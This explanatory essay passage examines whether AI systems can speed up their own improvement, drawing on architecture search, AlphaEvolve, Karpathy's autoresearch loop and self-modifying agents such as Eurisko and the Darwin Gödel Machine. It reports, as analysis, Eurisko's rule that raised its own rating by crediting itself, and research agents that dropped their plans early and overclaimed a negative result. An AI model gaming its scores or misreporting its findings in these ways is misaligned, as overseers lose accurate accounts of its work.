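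The units are only roughly comparable because Zoph and Le and the AmoebaNet team used an older type of GPU than the others. The 28 days come from the NASNet paper, but *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of 1,000 papers, says two weeks, which would halve the first figure. A training trick that hides a patch of each image also lowered the last four error rates. Without it, NASNet's error was 3.41%.

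A table of landmark papers can make a fairly continuous fall in search compute look like a jump. Here the compute needed for a search appears to drop abruptly in February 2018, when ENAS brought it down to half a GPU-day. At the rate of decline between the first two rows, it would have reached that level in late 2019, nearly two years later. But two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the table leaves out less famous methods. SMASH, which uses one network to generate the weights of others, had already brought a search down to 1.5 GPU-days, with an error of 4.03%.

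### A cheaper search is not a self-improving one

People came up with all of these savings, without help from the networks that the searches found. In 2016, Zoph and Le's program found a cell that beat the LSTM, but the controllers of NASNet and ENAS were still ordinary LSTMs. These controllers also started from random weights, so nothing carried over from earlier searches.

A better controller probably wouldn't have helped much, because nearly all the computing power went into training candidates. Finding networks that needed much less computation to train could have sped up later searches more directly. The largest NASNet needed 28% less computation to process an image than the previous best model. If the candidates in the next search had brought the same saving, that search would have run about 1.4 times as fast. This feedback effect is real, but tiny compared with the savings that people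 found.

In the growth equation, a one-off cut in the compute needed per search raises the pace *k* but leaves the power *p* unchanged. A laboratory that can suddenly run 1,000 searches with the compute that one used to take will progress faster for a while, but its thousandth search will need no less compute than its first.

Even that temporary boost was small, because searches that used less compute mostly found designs of about the same quality. ENAS used about 4,000 times fewer GPU-days than NASNet and had a slightly higher error rate. When Liu and colleagues searched with a deeper network, the compute doubled and the error rose from 2.76% to 2.88%, possibly because they hadn't retuned the other settings.

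Search also soon stopped accounting for most of the compute. Finding the DARTS cell took four GPU-days, and training a network built from it on ImageNet, a much larger set of images, took another 12. Eliminating the search would have saved only a quarter of the total. Architecture is also only one source of AI progress, alongside better data, better training methods and more compute.

### Random search comes close

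The elaborate search strategies may not have contributed much either. The obvious test is to compare their results with the best of a set of randomly chosen architectures, but early papers tried too few random designs for a fair comparison. Pham and colleagues compared ENAS with a single random design of each kind, and Liu and colleagues compared DARTS with the best of 24 random designs on images and the best of eight on text.

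Li and Talwalkar gave random search a fairer test with two versions, both using the DARTS search space and about as much compute as DARTS. In the first, they trained hundreds of random architectures briefly, gave the best quarter four times as much training, and repeated this until few were left. In the second, they trained shared weights on random architectures, then used those weights to score thousands more.

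| Method | CIFAR-10 error | Perplexity on text |
|---|---|---|
| ENAS, as rerun by Liu and colleagues | 2.91% | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as rerun by Li and Talwalkar | 2.78% | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 3.03% | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 2.85% | 55.5 |

The gap between DARTS and the better random search is seven of the 10,000 test images. Results varied more than that when the same random search was repeated. Six runs on images gave errors from 2.85% to 3.00%, and a second run on text gave a perplexity of 56.5. DARTS may still be slightly better on images, but most papers reported only one run, which can't show a difference this small. Li and Talwalkar checked 12 papers from leading conferences and found that none had released everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

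Quick tests can be misleading about which design is best. When Li and Talwalkar reran DARTS, the one of their four candidates that looked best after 100 passes through the training data was the worst after 600.

In 2019, Sciuto and colleagues showed that even one randomly drawn architecture can do well in a well-designed search space, according to *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019). They also found evidence that weight sharing could explain why some methods did poorly, as *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports. That is plausible because, as *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out, shared weights keep any single architecture from reaching its best performance. In tests across several search spaces, *To Share or Not To Share* (2020) found that weight sharing helped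 only inconsistently and that evolution was usually more reliable.

There is decent evidence that search strategy can matter. Real and colleagues ran evolution, the controller and random search five times each, with 20,000 candidates per run, and random search came last. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) used NASBench-101, a collection of architectures that other researchers had already trained, so the best one was known. The best of 2,000 random picks averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best architecture in the collection, so a better search strategy could have added at most about half a percentage point there.

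Random search does well largely because people had filled the search space with good designs. For NASNet, Zoph and colleagues chose the possible operations from those already common in successful networks. They also fixed the number of cell types, the size of each cell and how the cells fit together. They found that their controller's lead over random search was smaller than in the 2016 work, and took this as a sign that the new space was well built. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) also notes that the successful random searches took place in spaces already known to contain good architectures. People had therefore done much of the design work before the search began, as Arthur and Polak had when they listed goals for their circuits.

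### Could a much larger search still produce a jump?

In an exchange on an online forum, one participant argued that architecture search could still cause a sudden leap. In the participant's example, a company spends $1 billion on one search over a slightly new kind of architecture. The candidates may improve gradually during the search, but the world sees a jump if the last one reaches human-level intelligence and no model from before the search had come close. The participant thought this most plausible if nobody had run a search of that size before, or if the search took an unusual path.

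Another participant replied that the company would probably run a $100 million search first. With ten times the money, it could test at most ten times as many candidates or make them ten times as large. If the search picks at random, testing ten times as many raises its chance of success at most tenfold. The extra candidates may add little. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of *n* random candidates scores 1 − 1/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.990 for 100 candidates and 0.999 for 1,000. Designs that almost work should also be more common than designs that fully work, so the smaller search should first find a design that almost works.

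The first participant objected that real searches move from one design to a similar one rather than at random, and that a lucky run might reach a region earlier runs had missed. niplav's simulated searcher made jumps of roughly this kind when a higher peak came within reach. The critic answered that a jump requires a fragile design, which stops working after a slight change. A search that moves in small steps can find such a design only by luck, because nothing nearby works well enough to lead it there.

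The architectures from these searches were not very fragile. When Pham and colleagues randomly changed several connections in the ENAS cells, the error rate rose by 2.1 percentage points. Adding every possible shortcut between the layers of one of Zoph and Le's networks raised its error from 5.50% to 5.56%, and removing all the shortcuts raised it to 7.97%. This robustness supports the critic, although small image classifiers may be a poor guide to much more capable systems. The critic's argument also assumes that outsiders see the results of the smaller searches, which a company might keep secret.

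### Language models as designers

Newer methods use language models for some of the design work. These models are trained on human-written text and code, including work on neural networks. In *PhaseNAS* (2025), a small language model proposes varied architectures until one passes a set score, and then a larger model takes over and refines the most promising ones. People still define the groups of components the models can choose from and limit how much computation a design can use.

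*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026) goes further by having an AI planner define the search space. The planner marks 10 to 20 places in a network where the design can vary and lists four to eight options for each, which gives between about a million and a billion billion combinations. The program evaluates at most 160 of them, compared with Zoph and Le's 12,800, and stops a phase early if 64 evaluations in a row bring no improvement. It then fully trains the eight best designs. The early evaluations use shortened training, so the search could pick the wrong designs for the reason Li and Talwalkar found.

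*Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) says random search often matches or beats more structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few design choices. If so, an AI that knows which choices matter could save more compute than one that only searches cleverly among options people have listed.

A better language model might define a better search space, and the search might then find a better architecture for the next language model. PhaseNAS doesn't improve itself this way, because the networks it designs don't replace the language models that run the search. To test for self-improvement, researchers would have to use a model with the new design to run the next search and measure whether that search needed less compute to find an equally large improvement.

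## AI agents that search for faster code and training methods

Google came closer to AI that improves its own training in 2025, when its Gemini language models found a way to cut the training time of later Gemini models by 1%. They did this inside AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better programs. AlphaEvolve is an AI agent, meaning a language model takes many steps on its own, such as writing code, running it and reacting to the result.

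### How AlphaEvolve works

An engineer gives AlphaEvolve a working program and marks the parts it may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, which is code that runs any version of the program and gives it a score. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain in *AlphaEvolve*, a round of the search then goes like this:

1. AlphaEvolve picks a parent program from a database of earlier versions, plus a few others as inspiration.
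2. It shows these programs and their scores to a language model and asks for an improvement.
3. The model writes a set of edits, which AlphaEvolve applies to the parent.
4. The evaluator scores the result, usually starting with quick tests so that bad programs fail early.
5. AlphaEvolve adds the new program and its score to the database, where later rounds can build on it.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, so that the search doesn't get stuck on one approach. The 2025 version used a fast model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to propose many ideas, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to occasionally add better ones.

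Arthur and Polak's circuit program makes changes at random, as bacteria do, but a language model can draw on what it has learned about programming. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's 2023 predecessor, needed millions of proposals and did no better with larger models. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands, and it does better as the underlying model improves. Novikov and colleagues got worse results when they used only a small model, and also when they removed the database and started every round from the same initial program.

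A better Gemini makes AlphaEvolve a better searcher, which is half of a feedback loop. But the drop from millions of proposals to thousands overstates this effect, because people had also redesigned the system and each proposal now took more compute.

The search can find improvements that experts have missed. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best comparable method known since 1969. On a set of more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known answer for about 75% of them and beat it for about 20%.

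### How much faster Gemini's training became

The loop also depends on how much AlphaEvolve helps to make the next Gemini. Training a model mostly involves multiplying large matrices (grids of numbers). Small programs called kernels do this on the chip, and one of them splits each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it.

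AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule, scoring each candidate by the kernel's running time on real chips. Google's researchers collected matrix shapes that came up in practice, gave AlphaEvolve half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on new shapes. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

The two figures differ so much because the kernel takes up only a small part of the training time. A kernel that is 23% faster takes about 19% less time to run. If that saves 1% of the total, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. The parts of a process that don't speed up limit how fast the whole can get, a principle known as Amdahl's law.

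Halving the training time would take about 69 independent gains of 1%, because 0.99 multiplied by itself 69 times is about 0.5. These gains would have to come from many different parts of the training process, since this kernel alone could not supply them all.

AlphaEvolve's other contributions in 2025 were also modest. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that a new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of the company's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in a future TPU, but Novikov and colleagues note that software used later in the design process had independently found the same saving.

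The saving in labour may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that tuning the kernel used to take several months of dedicated engineering and now takes days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's announcement gives the earlier time as weeks, but either way the drop is large. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports that a similar system at Meta cut development time from weeks to hours. In one case study, most of the configurations tested ran 1.2 to 2 times as fast as before.

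People still have to decide what the evaluator should measure. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. Some of the work has therefore moved from writing the program to designing the evaluator.

### Google's results since then

By May 2026, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's update *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so it doesn't show whether AlphaEvolve now speeds up that training more than before.

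In November 2026, Google DeepMind reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had improved algorithms for quantum computers. Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026) says the computing resources needed for one calculation used in nuclear fusion research fell 11.8-fold. Existing quantum computers are too small to run these algorithms, so the agents couldn't test their ideas by timing them and had to prove each result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Ideas that passed went into a shared notebook, and every four hours agents from each team met in a virtual conference to compare proposals.

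This work shows that agents can search for designs that nobody can run yet, as long as a computer can check them another way. The work itself doesn't speed up AI training.

### Karpathy's automated research loop

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built a much simpler search, called autoresearch, and released it in March 2026. An agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and measures how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the change. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* gives the pace as about 12 experiments an hour on one GPU.

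Karpathy left the agent running for two days. Fortune (2026) reports that it carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements. The improvements also worked on a larger model that the agent hadn't used in its tests. When Karpathy applied all 20 to that model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

On average, each of the 20 changes cut the training time by about 0.6%. At that rate, halving it would take about 120 changes and 4,200 experiments, or 12 days at the pace of the first run. That assumes later improvements would be as large and as easy to find as the first 20.

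Later gains would probably be smaller. In a second round, Karpathy told the agent to look for ideas in another project that had already sped up the training of a similar model. Training time fell by 8%, from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a smaller gain than in the first round despite the outside help. Garry's List gives an earlier tally of 29 improvements in 276 experiments on a larger set-up, a much higher success rate than one in 35. These figures are consistent with shrinking gains but don't establish the pattern, because the set-ups differed and the totals don't show how large each gain was or when it came.

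Autoresearch also doesn't feed its gains back into the search. Every experiment lasts five minutes, however efficient the training code becomes, just as Lenski's bacteria are transferred once a day however fast they grow. More efficient code lets the model learn more in those five minutes, but the agent can't try more ideas per hour. The agent also runs on a different, far more capable language model than the one it trains, so its discoveries don't make it more capable.

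The same method works on ordinary software. The programmer Simon Willison describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, used a variant to find dozens of small speed-ups in an existing program. One made a type of text search about 40% faster, which cut the whole task's running time by 12%.

### Anthropic's repeated test

Giving successive models the same task shows how quickly they are improving at this kind of search, which AlphaEvolve's and Karpathy's results do not show. Anthropic gives each new model it releases some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026.

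A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast, and might do much better with several weeks. Still, the four-to-eight-hour figure suggests that in less than a year the models went from being useful assistants to outperforming a skilled person who has one working day.

Anthropic warns that 52 is not a real-world training speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. The other cases support this warning. AlphaEvolve saved 1% of Gemini's training time, and Karpathy's agent saved 11% on code he considered fairly well tuned. Google's engineers had presumably already found most of the easy gains.

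Even a real 52-fold speed-up in training code wouldn't make a laboratory 52 times as fast, because people would still have to choose what to study, wait for large training runs and check the results. The table uses Amdahl's law to show a laboratory's overall speed-up when one part of the work gets faster and the rest takes as long as before.

| Part of the work that gets faster | Whole laboratory if that part is 3 times as fast | Whole laboratory if that part is 52 times as fast |
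|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.07 times as fast | 1.11 times as fast |
| 50% | 1.5 times as fast | 1.96 times as fast |
| 90% | 2.5 times as fast | 8.5 times as fast |

If making code faster is only a tenth of the work, the increase from 3 to 52 matters little unless agents can also do nearly all the rest, in which case it matters a great deal.

Anthropic also gave its agents more freedom in an experiment on how a weak AI model could supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, roughly ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The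 result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

### Research questions without a score

Many research questions have no such score. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on two of them in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), using what they call shadow evaluations. They took the main questions from two research papers that weren't yet public, asked agents to write papers answering them, and had researchers who had written the original papers grade the results. The agents couldn't find the answers online, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

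One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, full web access, GPU time and a separate $3,000 to spend on the language model.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of 11 collaborators had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but this didn't happen. The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled their own early approaches.

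The graders gave the two finished papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents had dropped their best ideas after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent gave up on six approaches within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it was looking for could work, a conclusion the grader called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

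The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. In fifteen rounds, the AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the problems that the human graders later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started over with a new approach. They also left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

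The researchers repeated one of the two tasks with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software around it. This agent found more realistic data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending all $3,000 in just over two days and leaving nearly 100 hours unused.

The study is good evidence that agents in mid-2026 could fail badly at open-ended research, but weak evidence about how often they would. It covers two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The team's leaders were already known for doubting that AI would soon improve itself into superintelligence, and they disclose this bias. The agents also had no option to report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards its sweeping negative conclusion.

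Newer models might do better. Kirgis and colleagues planned to test Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's abilities in advanced AI research. The team had already given Fable 5 the records of the pilot runs and asked it to improve the software around their agents. It made broad changes based on a single example and didn't fix the main problems.

Anthropic has some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. It collected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked them what to do next. Another model, which could see how the session had ended, judged the answers. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models'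 suggestions only about 20% of the time. The models had therefore become better at avoiding known mistakes, but the test did not measure how well they plan a whole project.

### Why cheap automatic scoring matters

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch can work even though most of their attempts fail, because a computer rejects the failures without taking up an expert's time. Karpathy's agent failed in 34 of every 35 experiments. If an expert had needed a working day to judge each one, the 700 experiments would have taken nearly three years. An automatic test also catches mistakes that language models state confidently, and lets the search build on a result immediately.

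A score that takes little compute can still be misleading when a search uses it hundreds of times. If useless changes have a 2% chance of looking like improvements because of random variation, about 14 would pass in 700 experiments. So it matters that Google checked its new rule on fresh shapes, and that Karpathy's changes worked on a larger model.

Language models might provide the missing scores for open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that if AI reviewers could reliably recognise good work, developers could use their verdicts to train better research agents. The agents' own reviewer rejected the bad papers, but the test included no good ones, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. One outside AI reviewer recommended accepting some early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

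People disagree about how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect agents to bring quick gains on problems with a clear score, such as making existing systems more efficient, but they don't expect this to lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as new architectures come years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Agents already do much of that work well.

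Both sides could be right about different kinds of progress. A computer can easily score algorithmic efficiency, but an idea is harder to score if its value may only become clear after a large training run or if it opens a new line of research.

### From a discovery to the next model

Even when a search takes only days, its results can take months to improve the system that runs it. Novikov and colleagues estimate this delay at months for AlphaEvolve. A faster kernel reaches users soonest because it does the same calculation as the old one and can go into use once engineers have checked it. A new training method has no effect until someone trains a model with it, and a better TPU circuit can't be used until the chip is made.

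Agents can also directly shorten the work on a new model. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues, who cite the announcement, add that the 81-page technical document about the models does not mention this contribution.

Suppose a new model takes 180 days to make, including two days of automated search and 100 days of training. A discovery that cuts training time by 1% shortens the next round to 179 days. Making the search twice as fast saves only one more day. If the laboratory finds ten of these 1% cuts in every round, training time falls by nearly 10% per round and halves after about seven rounds, or roughly three years.

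Progress would speed up a little as the rounds got shorter, but the other 80 days of each round would limit the speedup. Stronger acceleration would require each new model to find more or larger gains than the last, even though the easiest ones had already been found. AlphaEvolve's results with better models suggest that this is possible for a while. A laboratory might also use the savings to train a larger model instead of finishing sooner, so each generation would take just as long but produce a more capable system.

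## Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve improves programs that other systems run. A coding agent can also edit the program that turns a language model into an agent, including the agent's tools, its instructions and the order of its steps. Editing that program is a programming task, so an agent that programs better might also be better at producing its successor.

A rising score doesn't show that an agent is getting better at improving itself, because a search can find better designs while the part that proposes changes stays the same. Under a stricter test in *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026), a system shows positive recursive gain if it helps build a successor that is more efficient at making improvements. The successor must either need less work than its predecessor to make a next improvement of similar size, or make a larger one with the same amount of work. Sunehag counts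 only a chain of such gains as recursive self-improvement, which is a much narrower definition than Ord's.

The test measures each improvement relative to the system that made it, because a fixed target gets easier to reach as systems approach it. If one agent takes thirty rounds to go from 20% to 45% on a benchmark and its successor takes one round to go from 45% to 50%, the successor may have needed fewer rounds only because it started closer to 50%.

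Sorting cards while searching them is a simple example of recursive gain. If a clerk looking for a name in an unsorted box splits the cards into A–M and N–Z as she searches and keeps the piles apart, her next search covers only about half the cards. Sunehag shows that a program that sorts in this way can make each of several successive rounds take fewer steps than the last. For improvements of a fixed size, the savings can't continue forever. If the first improvement takes 1,000 steps and each later one takes at least one step fewer than the one before, there can be at most 999 savings.

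Advances can also come faster even if each one takes more work. Suppose an advance takes 4,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours, and a laboratory has 1,000 researcher-hours and a million chip-hours each week. The advance takes at least four weeks. If agents take over half of the human work but double the computing, the next advance could take two weeks. Sunehag adds that more contributors and better sharing of results can have a similar effect. GitHub, where programmers store and share code, recorded 7.38 billion saved changes in September 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Some of that code goes into training later models.

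Faster progress at an AI company is weak evidence of recursive gain. Better evidence comes from comparing two searches that differ only in whether the improver can change.

### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built an early self-modifying program, Eurisko, around 1980. It followed rules of thumb, such as looking at the extreme cases of any idea that had proved useful. Eurisko stored these rules in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so a rule could create, change or delete other rules.

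Lenat used Eurisko to design a fleet for a 1981 tournament of a space-battle game. The fleet won, and Eurisko won again the next year after the organisers changed the rules. But Lenat had guided the search by hand, removing poor designs as it ran, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit for the first win. Self-modification also caused failures, such as a new rule that earned a very high rating just by adding its own name to the list of rules that had contributed to valuable discoveries.

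In *Why AM and EURISKO Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why such programs start well and then stall. Eurisko's predecessor, AM, made small random changes to short pieces of code, which often produced sensible mathematical ideas because of the programming language it used. As the ideas became more complicated, most changes produced nonsense. Lenat designed a better language for Eurisko's rules, but he came to think the program had too little background knowledge to keep finding good rules. He then spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge for computers.

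Eurisko could change its own rules, but good changes were still too rare to keep the search going. Language models partly solve this problem because they have learned what a sensible change looks like from a lot of human code.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* described a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test on programming tasks. Their system keeps the language model fixed and changes the code around it. A round goes like this:

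1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few working offspring.
2. A separate language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts ten tasks. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive and attempts 50 more.

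The first agent was deliberately simple. It could run commands, but it could edit a file only by replacing the whole file. Over 80 rounds, the search added tools for viewing and replacing part of a file. It also found better ways of working, such as making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real faults in open-source software, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

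Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran versions with one part removed. Polyglot, in the table, is a set of programming exercises in several languages. The first agent scored 14% on it.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| First agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
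| Parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% | – |

When the first agent made all the changes, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain didn't require self-modification. The other 11 points suggest that the improved agents were better at making further improvements. The full system also needed about two attempts to produce a working new agent, compared with about three for the first agent. This is direct evidence for the second link of the claim, that a better design reduces the work the next round needs, though the reduction is modest.

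Self-modification did badly without the archive, when the system always continued from its newest working agent and one poor change made every later improvement harder. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents, and a system that kept only the highest-scoring agent so far would have abandoned that line.

The comparison has some weaknesses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues ran the full system three times on Polyglot and got an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the ten-point gap there is probably not noise. They didn't do repeat runs on SWE-bench, the more expensive benchmark. The version with an unchanging improver cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system, partly because more of the full system's agents worked well enough to go through the longer tests. The cheaper version's gains tapered off early, so more money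 might not have helped it much, but a run with an equal budget would have settled this.

The search raised the agent's score from 20% to 50% in two weeks, which was quick but not a jump for the field. The best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's organisers had already scored 51% on the same tasks with the same language model.

### Better programmers and better parents

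The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores better on programming tasks is also better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found that this is only weakly true in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in 2025). They compared the scores that guided two earlier systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, with how well agents' descendants eventually did, and found correlations of only 0.27 to 0.44. In SICA, the best agent so far edits its own full codebase (*Hierarchical Self-Improvement*, 2026).

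Wang and colleagues instead judged each agent by the combined results of its family, meaning the agent and all its descendants. Suppose one agent solves six of ten tasks, but its two offspring solve three each. Another agent solves four, but its two offspring solve six each. The first agent has the better score, but its family has solved 12 of 30 tasks and the other family 16, so the search will tend to build on the second agent. The family score correlated with long-run success at 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot.

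The Huxley-Gödel Machine decides after every task whether to test an existing agent further or create a new one, so it wastes less computing on bad agents. It solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks with less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which solved 32. The two-task difference could easily be luck.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) kept that method of choosing parents and gave the agents more information about their failures. Earlier systems showed an agent the record of one failed task. This system can also show it two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another agent's attempt at the same task. Comparing its own attempts helps the agent separate a general weakness from a one-off mistake, and seeing another agent's attempt may reveal a method worth copying.

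The team ran both systems with the same small language model, the same starting agent and the same limits of 200 task attempts and 24 new agents. On Polyglot, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%, and the team's system raised it to 93.2%. The team's system scored 79.7% without the comparisons across tasks and 74.6% without those between agents. The gains on SWE-bench were smaller. The Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the team's system raised it to 78.3%. The team had the resources for few repeat runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

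These results show that the same language model can make much more progress in each round. But people invented both the family score and the new comparisons. As with neural architecture search, the large gains in search efficiency came from outside the search loop.

### Hyperagents and a direct test of the improver

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the step that decides what to change is also fixed. People wrote it for programming, and an agent that improves at another task, such as writing poetry, may not get better at changing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore put the part that does the task and the part that proposes changes into one program and let the agent edit both.

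On Polyglot, this extra freedom brought no clear benefit. The score on the training tasks rose from 14% to 34%, about as much as with the original system. The extra freedom did help in two other fields. In paper review, agents predicted whether conferences had accepted research papers. In the other field, they wrote the scoring rules used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores on new tasks in both fields after 100 rounds. The highest possible score for paper review is 1.

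| Version | Paper review | Robot training |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Improver never changes | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

Letting the improver change made a significant difference in both fields. The lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was not statistically significant, so the main achievement was matching human customisation automatically.

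Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tested the improvers separately, which comes closer to Sunehag's criterion than any other experiment. They took improvers that had developed on paper review and robot training tasks, froze them, and gave them 50 rounds to produce an agent that could grade answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The resulting agents had a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0% for agents produced by the original improver.

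The team also tested the two halves of the program separately. A transferred improver starting from the original task agent reached 62%, while the original improver starting from a transferred task agent reached 10%. So nearly all of the benefit came from a better improver. Some of the useful changes were ordinary. The agents had added a record of each version's score and notes on what had worked, for use in later rounds. In one note, an agent wrote that a version of the paper reviewer had become too harsh and suggested combining it with a more balanced one.

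This is good evidence that one search can make a later search more effective, even in a different field. But the gap between 0% and 63% overstates the difference. The original task agent scored zero because it didn't give its answers in the required format, so an improver that failed to fix the format got no credit for anything else. The test also limited the number of rounds but not the computing used in each.

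The advantage mostly disappeared in longer runs. When the improvers could keep modifying themselves for 200 rounds, those that began with the transferred version reached 64% and those that began from scratch reached 61%, a difference that could be due to chance. The transferred improver had already reached 63% in 50 rounds without being able to modify itself, so another 150 rounds and the freedom to modify itself added only about one percentage point. Earlier self-improvement gave the search a head start but didn't keep accelerating it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not yet established self-accelerating improvement.

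### The limits of an unchanged model

All of these systems rewrite only the code around the language model, and critics can reasonably object that this will soon stop helping. Better tools let a model use more of its ability, but once the tools work well, most of the remaining failures come from the model's own reasoning, which changes to the surrounding code cannot fix. Ord expects this kind of loop to run out of useful changes quickly, and Zhang, Hu and colleagues agree that the model limits their system.

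Tests with other models partly support the objection. The Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run used OpenAI's o3-mini and raised the full-benchmark score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improved code raised the score only from 32.0% to 33.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 35.6% to 36.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most of the changes had apparently fixed problems that the Claude models didn't have.

On SWE-bench, though, the improved code raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0% to 59.5%, a larger gain than for the model used in the search. Liu, Liu and colleagues got a similar result with their SWE-bench agent, where the improved code raised the score of the more capable DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 45% to 75%. With the original code, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had scored well below the small model, so that code had evidently kept it from using much of its ability.

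Improved code can also carry over to new tasks. The agent that Liu, Liu and colleagues developed on Polyglot raised the score on a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lowered it from 16.7% to 13.3%.

The code around a model can improve its performance far more than a quick look at the model suggests, but most of the large gains started from code that was simple or suited the model badly. It is harder to tell how soon the gains run out, because an agent that scores 93% on Polyglot has almost no room to improve there, whether or not it could improve on harder work.

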